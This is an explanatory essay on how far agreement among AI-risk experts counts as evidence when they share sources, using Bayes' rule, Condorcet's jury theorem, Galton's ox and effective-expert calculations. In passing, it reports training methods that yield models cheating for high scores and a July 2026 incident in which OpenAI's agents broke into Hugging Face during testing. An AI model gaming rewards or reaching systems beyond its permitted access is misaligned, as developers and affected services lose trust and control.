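# How much agreement among AI experts counts as evidence when the experts share sources

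## What it means for agreement to be evidence

When many experts accept a claim, outsiders usually take that as a reason to accept it too. How good a reason it is depends on how the experts came to agree. Ten scientists who each ran a separate experiment support a claim more strongly than ten who read the same paper, because one mistake in the paper would mislead all ten. Statisticians study this problem as the pooling of dependent judgements, philosophers study it within the theory of testimony, and psychologists test whether people notice it. It comes up in medicine, in climate science, in court, and in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), where people on both sides cite the number of experts who share their view.

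A case from November 2026 illustrates the problem. On Friday 13 November, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave European Union leaders in Dublin a "stark message" about AI's potential to destroy the world, according to LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*. Earlier that week, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's nonprofit board, had told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Myle (2026) paired the two men under the headline *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings*, which would lead a reader to count two experts.

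How many experts stand behind the warning about AI depends on which part of it is in question. Hinton had been saying that systems smarter than humans might arrive within ten years. Then he went to Christiano's lectures, heard 18 months, found it terrifying and decided to pass it on to government leaders that Friday, as he recounts in Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*. So on timing, his agreement with Christiano may be worth little more than one expert's opinion. But his view on whether AI is dangerous at all is much older than the lectures. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026).

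### Claims, endorsers and sources

A claim is a statement definite enough to be true or false. Christiano carefully defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and nobody who wanted to stop them could, including the US president (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). The word "high" in "high risk" is less definite. In September Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years, and in November he spoke of something like a coin flip if the laboratories build as fast as they can.

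Counting the experts who agree with a claim is misleading when the claim is loosely stated. The figure of 18 months, for instance, appears in at least two different claims. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano sees "material risk" of a takeover within six to 18 months. Two months earlier, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*, he had cited an OpenAI prediction that AI could be capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months. A person can accept the prediction about research and reject the claim about takeover, so a count of everyone who says "18 months" would combine support for different claims.

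An endorser is a person or body that states agreement with a claim. A primary source is the dataset, experiment, argument or person from which an endorser's belief ultimately comes. Hinton endorses the short timescale and says his source for it is Christiano. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) lists Christiano's main sources: the speed of AI progress in mathematics, training methods that produce models which cheat for high scores, and the incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, while being tested, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Both endorsements therefore rest on a few incidents and measurements, and on a chain of argument that connects them to a takeover.

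Judgements are independent when their errors are unrelated, so that once the truth is known, one judgement is no help in guessing another. Independent judges may still agree often, because competent judges are often both right. Judgements are dependent when some link makes the judges more likely to endorse the same false claims. Suppose two judges assess a hundred false claims and each mistakenly endorses thirty. If their errors are unrelated, about nine of them will overlap, but if the second judge copies the first, all thirty will.

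### Three kinds of dependence

Experts may share data. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports that 463 AI experts from 34 countries, including Hinton, signed a letter in 2026 asking developers to keep AI models with advanced hacking abilities off the internet by default. The signatories cited security failures that AI organisations had themselves disclosed. An error in those disclosures could mislead all 463 signatories and also Christiano, since he relies on the Hugging Face incident in his lectures.

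Experts may also share an argument or an assumption, even when they have looked at different data. One argument behind many short timescales is that AI systems will soon do AI research and produce better AI systems, which will do the research faster still. In *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Raj describes Christiano's version, in which full automation could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in the near-decade since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Christiano allows that the evidence is uncertain, and that diminishing returns and a shortage of computing power push the other way. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned of the same self-improving loop, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*. Although the two men work in different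 places, both will be wrong for the same reason if diminishing returns turn out to be stronger than the argument allows.

Agreement among sceptics is equally hard to interpret. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. More than half said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks, would need a technological breakthrough. The percentage would be the same whether those researchers had many separate reasons or all had in mind one familiar argument about the limits of current methods.

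Finally, an endorser may defer to a person, adopting a view because someone else holds it without judging the reasons. Hinton's new timescale looks like deference, but he attended lectures full of argument and is better placed than almost anyone to assess it. If he weighed Christiano's reasons and found them good, the two men share an argument; he deferred only if he took the number on trust. Senator Bernie Sanders is a clearer example. He cited Hinton's 10 to 20% in calling for action, and the estimate appears without its thirty-year limit in Common Dreams' account of his remarks.

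Real groups of experts usually have more than one of these links. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, responded that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* reports that other senior staff also endorsed the warning. People at one company are likely to see the same internal results, hear the same arguments and trust the same senior colleagues, which is a reason to count them as a smaller number of independent experts. Sharing an employer doesn't make them ill-informed, though,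 and they may know things that outsiders don't.

### How much one endorsement is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an endorsement supports a claim. It is the probability of the endorsement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

likelihood ratio = P(endorsement, if the claim is true) ÷ P(endorsement, if the claim is false)

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds because it then takes a single multiplication. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.

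odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true before a judge endorses it, and the judge is right 70% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. The judge would endorse the claim with 70% probability if it were true and 30% if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 7/3, or about 2.3. Multiplying the starting odds of 1/4 by 7/3 gives odds of 7/12, which is a probability of 7/19, or about 37%.

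Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such claims, 200 are true, and the judge endorses 140 of them. The other 800 are false, and the judge wrongly endorses 240. So 140 of the 380 endorsed claims are true, again about 37%. An endorsed claim is still more likely false than true because it started at only 20%, which surprises people who expect a 70% reliable judge's endorsement to make a claim 70% likely. If the judge had rejected the claim, the ratio would have been 3/7 and the probability would have dropped to just under 10%.

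The calculation depends on how differently the judge behaves when the claim is true and when it is false, not on the judge's eminence. Someone who endorses 90% of alarming claims, whether true or false, has a likelihood ratio of 1, so their endorsement should not change anyone's estimate. Someone who endorses 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones has a ratio of 1.5, which raises the claim's probability from 20% to only about 27%. But if that same person declines to endorse the claim, its probability falls from 20% to about 6%, a bigger drop than the 70% judge could produce. An opinion is stronger evidence when it goes against the person's usual leaning, as with reassurance from someone who is usually alarmed or a warning from someone who usually plays the danger down.

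The 70% is an assumption made for the sake of the arithmetic. For a weather forecaster, one could measure it by comparing some years of forecasts with the weather. Nobody can do that for forecasts of an AI takeover, so anyone who assigns a likelihood ratio to Christiano's or Hinton's endorsement has to judge for themselves how reliable that expert is. Another complication is that experts on AI risk often endorse a probability. Hubinger claims that the risk exceeds 10%, and he can be right even if the catastrophe never comes.

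### Three questions inside one headcount

People use a count of experts to answer three questions: whether a claim is true, whether the published evidence supports it, and whether the experts believe it. The count is direct evidence only of what the experts believe, and only if they say what they think.

Surveys of experts measure opinion, but people often cite them to support claims about the world. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds that superintelligence built with current methods would end in catastrophe, did this in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). He cited a survey of AI researchers in which the median view was something like a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone. The inference may be sound, but it depends on a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a median of 10% is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Saeri, Graham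 and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and they warn in a footnote that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* nevertheless opens by putting the risk that AI does mass harm, or acquires dangerous abilities with weapons, at one in five over five years, and credits the experts only at the end of the sentence.

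Critics of AI warnings also address different questions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disputes the claim itself, arguing that the risk of an unstoppable takeover is overblown. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, objects to the lack of evidence. According to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, she says people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. A list of worried researchers does not answer her objection, because she could grant that they are all sincere. Even if she is right, that does not make extinction unlikely. Staff at an AI company may have seen unpublished results, and a danger can be real before anyone knows how to measure it.

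### Why claims about AI lean on agreement

In some fields, experts can check a claim directly, and after that the number of people who believed it no longer matters. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, recently said he believed he had found, with Claude's help, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Common Dreams noted that nobody had verified it, but other mathematicians can check the proof line by line.

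A forecast of an AI takeover cannot be checked in this way, because the event has not happened. Myle reports Christiano as saying that it also has no historical reference class, meaning no set of similar past cases from which to calculate a frequency. The sceptical forecast, that current methods will stall well short of human abilities, is also about something that has not happened yet.

Few people can examine the most advanced systems for themselves. In September 2026 CBS News reported that Anthropic had not shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security bodies outside the United States. That excluded Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the world's most experienced testers, which had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. If a national testing institute has to rely on what a company publishes, so do most professors and nearly all journalists. Christiano predicts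 that much of AI development will soon be so hard for humans to follow that even the developers will need AI systems to review other AI systems.

When people have little evidence they can check directly, they count experts. In November, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked "how many more of the engineers and scientists" must give warning before Congress regulates the AI industry. But the experts face the same shortage of evidence as everyone else. They have few events to study and few systems open to inspection, so they turn to the same incident reports, the same few arguments and the same well-placed insiders. The less anyone can check directly, the more tempted people are to count experts, and the more likely those experts are to share sources.

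## Why agreement among independent judges is strong evidence

If a claim has a 20% chance of being true, an endorsement from one judge who is right 70% of the time raises that chance to about 37%. Endorsements from ten such judges raise it to about 99.9%, provided their errors are unrelated.

When judges are independent, one judge's verdict doesn't change the probability of another's, given whether the claim is true. If each of ten such judges has a 0.7 chance of endorsing a true claim and a 0.3 chance of endorsing a false one, the chance that all ten endorse it is 0.7^10 if the claim is true and 0.3^10 if it is false. The likelihood ratio for the whole panel is therefore (7/3)^10, which is one judge's ratio raised to the tenth power.

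odds after ten endorsements = 1/4 × (7/3)¹⁰ ≈ 1/4 × 4,784 ≈ 1,196

Odds of 1,196 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 99.9%. A judge who rejects the claim multiplies the odds by 3/7, which exactly cancels one endorsement. If the panel splits 7 to 3 in favor, the effect on the odds is the same as four endorsements and no rejections.

odds after a 7 to 3 split = 1/4 × (7/3)⁷ × (3/7)³ = 1/4 × (7/3)⁴ ≈ 7.4

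That is a probability of about 88%.

| Judges for and against | Likelihood ratio of the panel | Probability of the claim, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 6 to 4 | 5.4 | 58% |
| 7 to 3 | 30 | 88% |
| 8 to 2 | 161 | 98% |
| 10 to 0 | 4,784 | 99.9% |

When judges are independent and equally reliable, the strength of their evidence depends only on the margin, which is the number who endorse the claim minus the number who reject it. A 52 to 48 split supports the claim exactly as strongly as a 7 to 3 split, because the margin is four in both cases, although most people would call the larger panel divided.

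Unanimity should be rare, though. In a million claims of this kind, 200,000 are true, and all ten judges endorse only about 5,650 of those, or less than 3%. All ten also endorse about five of the 800,000 false ones. A panel that is regularly unanimous must contain judges who are right much more than 70% of the time, or judges whose opinions are linked.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form of his theorem. The theorem assumes that there are two possible answers, one of them correct, and that every judge has the same probability, above one half, of being right. It also assumes that whether one judge is right is independent of whether the others are. Under those conditions, the probability that a majority is right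 increases as the panel grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties), approaching certainty.

If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%, because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. So the majority is right 64.8% of the time, a little better than a single judge. With 11 judges, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101, about 98%. Of 101 judges, about 40 are usually wrong, so the majority is wrong only if at least 11 more make mistakes.

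Weaker judges need much larger panels to reach the same accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, if each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority vote passes 80% accuracy with 17 judges. If each is right 51% of the time, passing 80% takes 1,771 judges.

The theorem reverses when judges are right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%. In the running example, ten unanimous endorsements from such judges would lower the claim's probability from 20% to about 0.4%. An outsider who knew how bad the judges were could believe the opposite of what they said, but one who assumed they were good would be misled.

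Judges can have this problem despite a respectable overall record. The judge described earlier endorses 90% of true alarming claims and 60% of false ones. If half the claims are true, that judge is right 65% of the time overall but only 40% of the time on false claims, so a majority of 101 such judges would endorse almost every false claim. The vote count would still be informative to anyone who knew these rates. About 90 in 100 judges would endorse a true claim and about 60 in 100 a false one, so a vote of 60 to 40 in favour would be very strong evidence that the claim is false.

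### Galton's ox

AI experts often give numbers, such as years or probabilities, which people usually summarise by taking the average or the middle value. The classic demonstration that this can work comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors competed for prizes by guessing what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analysed the 787 usable guesses. The middle guess was 1,207 lb, which was 9 lb (0.8%) above the actual weight of 1,198 lb. Individual guesses were much less accurate. Half fell outside the range from 1,162 to 1,236 lb, and one in ten fell below 1,074 or above 1,293 lb.

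The crowd did even better than Galton reported. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found copying errors in his article. The middle guess was really 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb. The mean guess was also 1,197 lb, so it was correct to the nearest pound.

It is less clear how expert this crowd was. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that the competitors were experts. Galton replied that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts and that some of the guesses were wild, but he admitted that he had no facts to test this. Some competitors were certainly butchers and farmers, who regularly guess an animal's weight and then learn the true figure. The competitors also had a reason to try, and Galton thought them "uninfluenced by oratory and the like".

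Crowds often do well, but rarely this well. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* mentions dozens of successful studies, on tasks ranging from answering general knowledge questions to identifying phishing websites. However, *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) found that the crowd's average missed by about 20% across a large set of economic forecasting contests, and it suggests that people remember the successes selectively.

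### Why averaging works, and what it cannot remove

Suppose three forecasters predict what an AI system will score next year on a test marked out of 100. They say 48, 54 and 72, and the score turns out to be 60. Their average is 58, which misses by 2, while the closest single forecast misses by 6.

| Forecaster | Estimate | Squared error (distance from 60) | Squared distance from the average, 58 |
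|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 144 | 100 |
| B | 54 | 36 | 16 |
| C | 72 | 144 | 196 |
| Mean | 58 | 108 | 104 |

The average squared error is 108 and the spread, meaning the average squared distance from the group's own average, is 104. The difference between them is 4, which is the squared error of the average. This is true of any set of estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the estimates

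To see why, we can split each person's error into the distance from their estimate (x) to the group's average (m) and the distance from that average to the truth (t).

(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Averaging each term over the whole group removes the middle term, because the distances above and below an average always cancel. The average squared error therefore equals the spread plus the squared error of the average, and moving the spread to the other side gives the identity. Scott Page, who studies collective decisions, popularized it as the diversity prediction theorem. It follows from algebra alone, so the estimates need not be independent, as *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out. In Galton's case, the guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb. The average squared error and the spread were both about 3,830, so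 the squared error of the average was close to zero.

The identity does not imply that a more varied group will be more accurate. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that extra variety usually comes with extra individual error. For example, if a fourth forecaster who knows nothing about the test says 0, the spread rises from 104 to about 709, but the average falls to 43.5 and now misses by 16.5.

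Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose all three forecasters had overlooked a new training method and each guessed 20 points lower, at 28, 34 and 52. The spread is still 104, but the average is now 38, which is off by 22 points. Before the result came in, nobody could have used the forecasters' agreement to tell which panel was more accurate.

More forecasters would not help much either. If each has an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 20 points, on top of a shared error of 10, then

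expected squared error of the average of n forecasters = 10² + 20²/n

One forecaster typically misses by about 22 points, the average of ten by about 12, and the average of a hundred by just over 10. Adding more forecasters will still leave an error of about 10. So for estimates, the condition that corresponds to Condorcet's requirement that judges be right more than half the time is that they be unbiased, meaning right on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this condition essential but "suspicious".

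### Do AI forecasts meet the conditions?

The best test so far of whether AI forecasters share errors is a 2022 tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) predicted AI progress and other matters. Participants tried to persuade one another, so their forecasts were not meant to be fully independent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%.

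If the forecasters' errors had been unrelated, some forecasters would have been too optimistic about AI and offset the others. But one surprise, how fast language models improved, probably explains all four results, so they are a weaker test than they seem. The forecasters also expected clean hydrogen and carbon capture to advance faster than they did, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. A shared bias can also disappear. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast in a later survey on AI progress in 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

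It is also uncertain whether AI forecasters are right more often than not, as the condition requires. In the 2022 tournament they easily beat educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. That comparison is a little unfair to them, since many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

Experts are also less likely to recognise a true claim when it is specific. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, a climate panel can easily recognise that temperatures will rise, but it will struggle to recognise that they will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees, even if that is true. The claim that AI will take over within 18 months is similarly specific. Suppose cautious forecasters each endorse 20% of such claims when they are true and 2% when they are false. Nearly every true claim will be rejected by most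 of them, yet each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 10. So even if most experts reject a precise and alarming forecast, a minority who independently accept it may be strong evidence in its favour. The same applies to a precise forecast that AI progress will stop in a particular year.

Condorcet's theorem requires a correct answer to exist but doesn't require anyone to learn it, so the theorem can still hold when feedback is slow. But slow feedback makes it hard to know whether the judges are any good, and it deprives them of the practice that the Plymouth butchers had. The next answers from the 2022 tournament are due in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a panel forecasting AI's impact on society by 2040. In the tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so a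 good record on questions about benchmarks gave little guidance about whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

Some questions may never get an agreed answer. The tournament's organisers needed a way to settle whether artificial general intelligence exists by 2030, so they asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that it does. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. People who agree about the technology could still disagree about what Bostrom would say.

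There may also be too little evidence for any number of judges to get the answer right. The theorem works best when each new judge brings new evidence, as when several doctors run separate tests on one patient. Claims about what a current AI system can do nearly fit this case because ten laboratories can each run their own test, though all ten results could be misleading if the system was trained on the test questions. Forecasters can't each gather new evidence about the 2030s in this way, so an eleventh forecaster mostly adds another reading of the same facts. Under the jury theorems that allow for shared evidence, even a huge majority is only as reliable as that evidence.

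### Crowds that are biased but still useful

It can be wise to listen to the group even when these conditions fail. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' estimates has a lower expected squared error than the estimate of one member picked at random. They allow the members to be biased and their judgements to be correlated. When the average is simple and every member is equally likely to be picked, the identity already guarantees that the crowd does at least as well, because the spread can never be negative. Davis-Stober and colleagues extend the comparison to unequal weights and to picking members by skill, and find that the crowd's advantage rarely depends on these choices.

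They tested the idea on data from a sports betting study in which Simmons and colleagues had deliberately increased the bettors' bias by changing the information given to them. The crowd's predictions weren't particularly accurate, but they were still more accurate than individuals' predictions in every version of the experiment.

Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that a weighted average of a group's judgments is almost always better than relying on one member's, unless the best member can be identified with certainty. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) explains that this is hard because people are often misled by signs such as confidence and talkativeness. This matters for AI because the experts the public hears most are not necessarily the most accurate.

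Davis-Stober and colleagues also find that the best person to add to a crowd is the one whose errors differ most from everyone else's, even if that person is less skilled. The three forecasters who guessed 28, 34 and 52 were all too low, since the answer was 60. A fourth who says 90 misses by 30 points, which is worse than two of them, but raises the average to 51, so that it misses by 9 instead of 22. Before the result is known, however, this forecaster looks no different from a crank like the one who said 0, whose guess did not help.

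Averaging guarantees only that a group's forecast is no worse than its typical member's, so the average can still be far off when the typical member is. The identity also holds for probabilities, if an event that happens counts as 1 and an event that doesn't counts as 0. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad gold medal then has a squared error of about 0.95, whereas someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

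Independence also doesn't guarantee that a majority is more reliable than a single judge. If 11 independent judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only about 25% of the time, so an outsider would do better to follow one judge picked at random.

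## How shared sources reduce the number of independent opinions

The forecasters who shared an error of 10 points, on top of private errors of 20, could not bring their average's error below 10, however many of them there were. Five forecasters with the same individual accuracy but unrelated errors would match that limit. One forecaster of either kind has an expected squared error of 10² + 20², or 500, so the average of five independent ones has an expected squared error of 500/5, or 100, which is a typical error of 10 points.

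### The effective number of experts

Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with the error correlation, ρ, which is 0 when two experts' errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Suppose n experts are right on average, each has an expected squared error of σ², and every pair has the same ρ. The error of their average is the sum of their errors divided by n. Squaring that sum gives n² products. Of these, n are the square of one expert's error, and each averages σ². The other n(n − 1) are products of two different experts' errors, and each averages ρσ².

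expected squared error of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For m independent experts it would be σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This m is the effective number of experts, the number of independent experts who would carry as much information as the dependent group. The comparison comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, and Clemen and Winkler call the upper bounds they found "remarkably low".

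| Error correlation ρ | 10 experts | 272 experts | 1,580 experts | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 272 | 1,580 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 73 | 94 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 18.7 | 19.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The forecasters with the shared 10-point error have a ρ of 0.2, because the shared part accounts for 100 of the 500. If ρ were also 0.2 for the 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues asked about AI risks, they would count as about 4.9 independent experts. A survey of 1,580 would count as about 5.0, so more than 1,300 extra experts would add less than a tenth of one independent opinion. The 0.2 is only an illustration, since nobody measured these experts' errors to get it. If ρ were 0.05, the larger survey would count as about 20 independent experts instead of 5. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent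 Information Sources*, likewise found the pooled result "quite sensitive" to the degree of dependence.

If the larger survey is a random sample, the extra 1,300 people do still give a more precise picture of opinion in the field.

Experts don't all depend on one another equally. Suppose ten colleagues have errors that correlate at 0.8, and one outsider's errors are unrelated to theirs. The ten count as 1.2 independent experts and the outsider counts as one, so all eleven together hold as much information as 2.2 independent experts. But a simple average gives the outsider only one-eleventh of the weight, so it is only as informative as the average of 1.5 independent experts.

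### Endorsers who relay one source

The same limit applies when experts answer yes or no. Suppose a single experiment gives the right answer about a claim with probability r, whether the claim is true or false. The endorsers know nothing else about the claim, and they sometimes misread or misremember the result. Each endorses the claim with probability a if the experiment said yes and with a lower probability, b, if it said no, and their slips are unrelated. If all n of them endorse the claim,

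likelihood ratio = [r·aⁿ + (1 − r)·bⁿ] / [(1 − r)·aⁿ + r·bⁿ]

The top line is the probability of n endorsements if the claim is true. Either the experiment was right and all n people relayed its positive result, or it was wrong and all n endorsed the claim despite a negative result. The bottom line is the same calculation for a false claim. As n grows, bⁿ becomes negligible compared with aⁿ, and the ratio approaches r/(1 − r), the experiment's likelihood ratio.

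If r is 0.7, a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, a claim that starts at 20% fares as follows.

| Endorsers, all in favour | Likelihood ratio, one shared source | Probability | Likelihood ratio, a separate source each | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.68 | 30% | 1.68 | 30% |
| 2 | 2.14 | 35% | 2.83 | 41% |
| 3 | 2.29 | 36% | 4.77 | 54% |
| 10 | 2.33 | 37% | 182 | 98% |

Ten endorsers make it almost certain that the experiment's result was positive, but they can't show that the result was correct. Even someone who had read the result directly would give the claim only a 37% probability of being true. If one judge with a separate source, who was right 70% of the time, also endorsed the claim, that probability would rise to 58%.

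Disagreement also matters less when everyone relies on one source, because the dissenters have probably just misread it. If seven of the ten endorse the claim and three reject it, the likelihood ratio is still 2.27, because a 7 to 3 split is much more likely if the experiment supported the claim than if it didn't. With ten independent judges who were each right 70% of the time, going from unanimity to a 7 to 3 split cut the ratio from 4,784 to 30.

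Agreement based on a single source can still be strong evidence. If an experiment is right 99% of the time, its likelihood ratio is 99, and its result can raise the probability of a claim from 20% to 96%. One careful experiment may therefore be better evidence about what an AI system can do than a panel of independent guesses, so it makes sense to examine the experiment itself.

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives an example in which two friends, Alex and Jessie, each say that a storm is coming tomorrow. Weather reports are right 80% of the time. Alex's statement raises the chance of a storm from 50% to 68%. Jessie's then raises it to 82% if they heard different reports, but only to 76% if they heard the same one. Adding more friends who heard that same report could never raise the chance above 80%, which is less than the 82% from two friends with separate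 reports.

### Juries that see the same evidence

According to Condorcet's theorem, a large enough jury is nearly certain to reach the right verdict. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain why real juries fall short of this. They imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. The hair convinces the jurors that the person is guilty, and adding more jurors would not help because they would see the same hair.

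In their model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence, so jurors are independent given the evidence but not given the truth. Suppose an outsider knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that ten jurors have voted to acquit. Under Condorcet's assumption, those votes would not help predict the eleventh. In a real court, the outsider would suspect that the evidence is misleading and that the eleventh juror will probably vote to acquit too.

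Dietrich and List compare each juror with an ideal observer, who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could but doesn't know the truth. They assume each juror is more likely than not to agree with this observer. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the observer, and its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. A unanimous guilty verdict from a huge jury then has a likelihood ratio equal to the probability that the evidence points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, divided by the probability that it does so if the defendant is innocent. For the single experiment, this ratio is again r/(1 − r).

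This creates a problem for courts. Suppose a defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent before the trial, and evidence misleads one time in ten. The jury's verdict can then raise the probability of guilt to at most 90%. If the court takes "beyond reasonable doubt" to mean 95%, it can't convict, even if ten million jurors all vote guilty.

Enlarging a panel helps more when the shared evidence is hard to interpret than when it is clear. Suppose the evidence is misleading 30% of the time, and each juror reads it as the ideal observer would only 55% of the time. A single juror is then right 52% of the time, but the majority of a large jury is right almost 70% of the time. If the evidence is so clear that each juror reads it correctly 95% of the time, a single juror is already right 68% of the time, and adding more jurors helps very little.

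Other jury theorems give more optimistic results. In 1992 Krishna Ladha studied voters whose opinions are linked because they belong to the same schools of thought. Dietrich and List explain that in models of this kind, the probability that the majority is right still approaches certainty if the votes aren't too highly correlated, although more voters are needed. In *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, Pivato (2017) gives a general condition for this result. The average covariance between voters, which measures how much their opinions vary together, must become small as the population grows.

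How much new experts add depends on whether they share errors with the experts already counted. Imagine 1,000 experts in 100 separate groups of ten, with an error correlation of 0.5 inside each group and none between groups. Each group counts as about 1.8 independent experts, so all 1,000 count as about 180, and every new group would add another 1.8. If all 1,000 belonged to one group with the same correlation, they would count as about two, and more experts from that group would add almost nothing. AI researchers who follow the same few published measurements are closer to the single group, even if they work in many countries.

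Experts can share more than evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, point out that sunny weather might make a whole jury more lenient, although it has nothing to do with the case. They therefore treat judgements as independent only conditional on the truth and every common influence. A problem is "easy" if the evidence and circumstances make each person more likely to be right than wrong, and "hard" if they make each person more likely to be wrong. On a hard problem, adding people makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

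For example, suppose 70% of problems are easy and each judge is right 60% of the time on those and 40% of the time on the rest. One judge is then right 54% of the time overall, a majority of 11 judges about 60% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 69%. Adding more judges can't raise the majority's accuracy above 70%, the share of easy problems. Predicting whether AI would soon win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad was a hard problem in this sense before 2025, since most of the forecasters in the 2022 tournament were misled in the same direction.

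A large group can even be less accurate than one of its members when most problems are easy. Suppose 60% of problems are easy and 40% are hard, and each judge is right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 45% of the time on the hard ones. One judge is then right 72% of the time overall. The majority vote of a very large group is right on nearly all the easy problems and wrong on nearly all the hard ones, so it is right only about 60% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that this can happen when judges are further above one half on easy problems than below it on hard ones, or the reverse.

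### Experts who also have information of their own

Most experts are partly independent. They have read the same papers as their colleagues, but they have also run tests or seen results that others haven't. In *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987), Clemen studied how to pool such opinions and reported that even simple examples lead to "surprising general insights".

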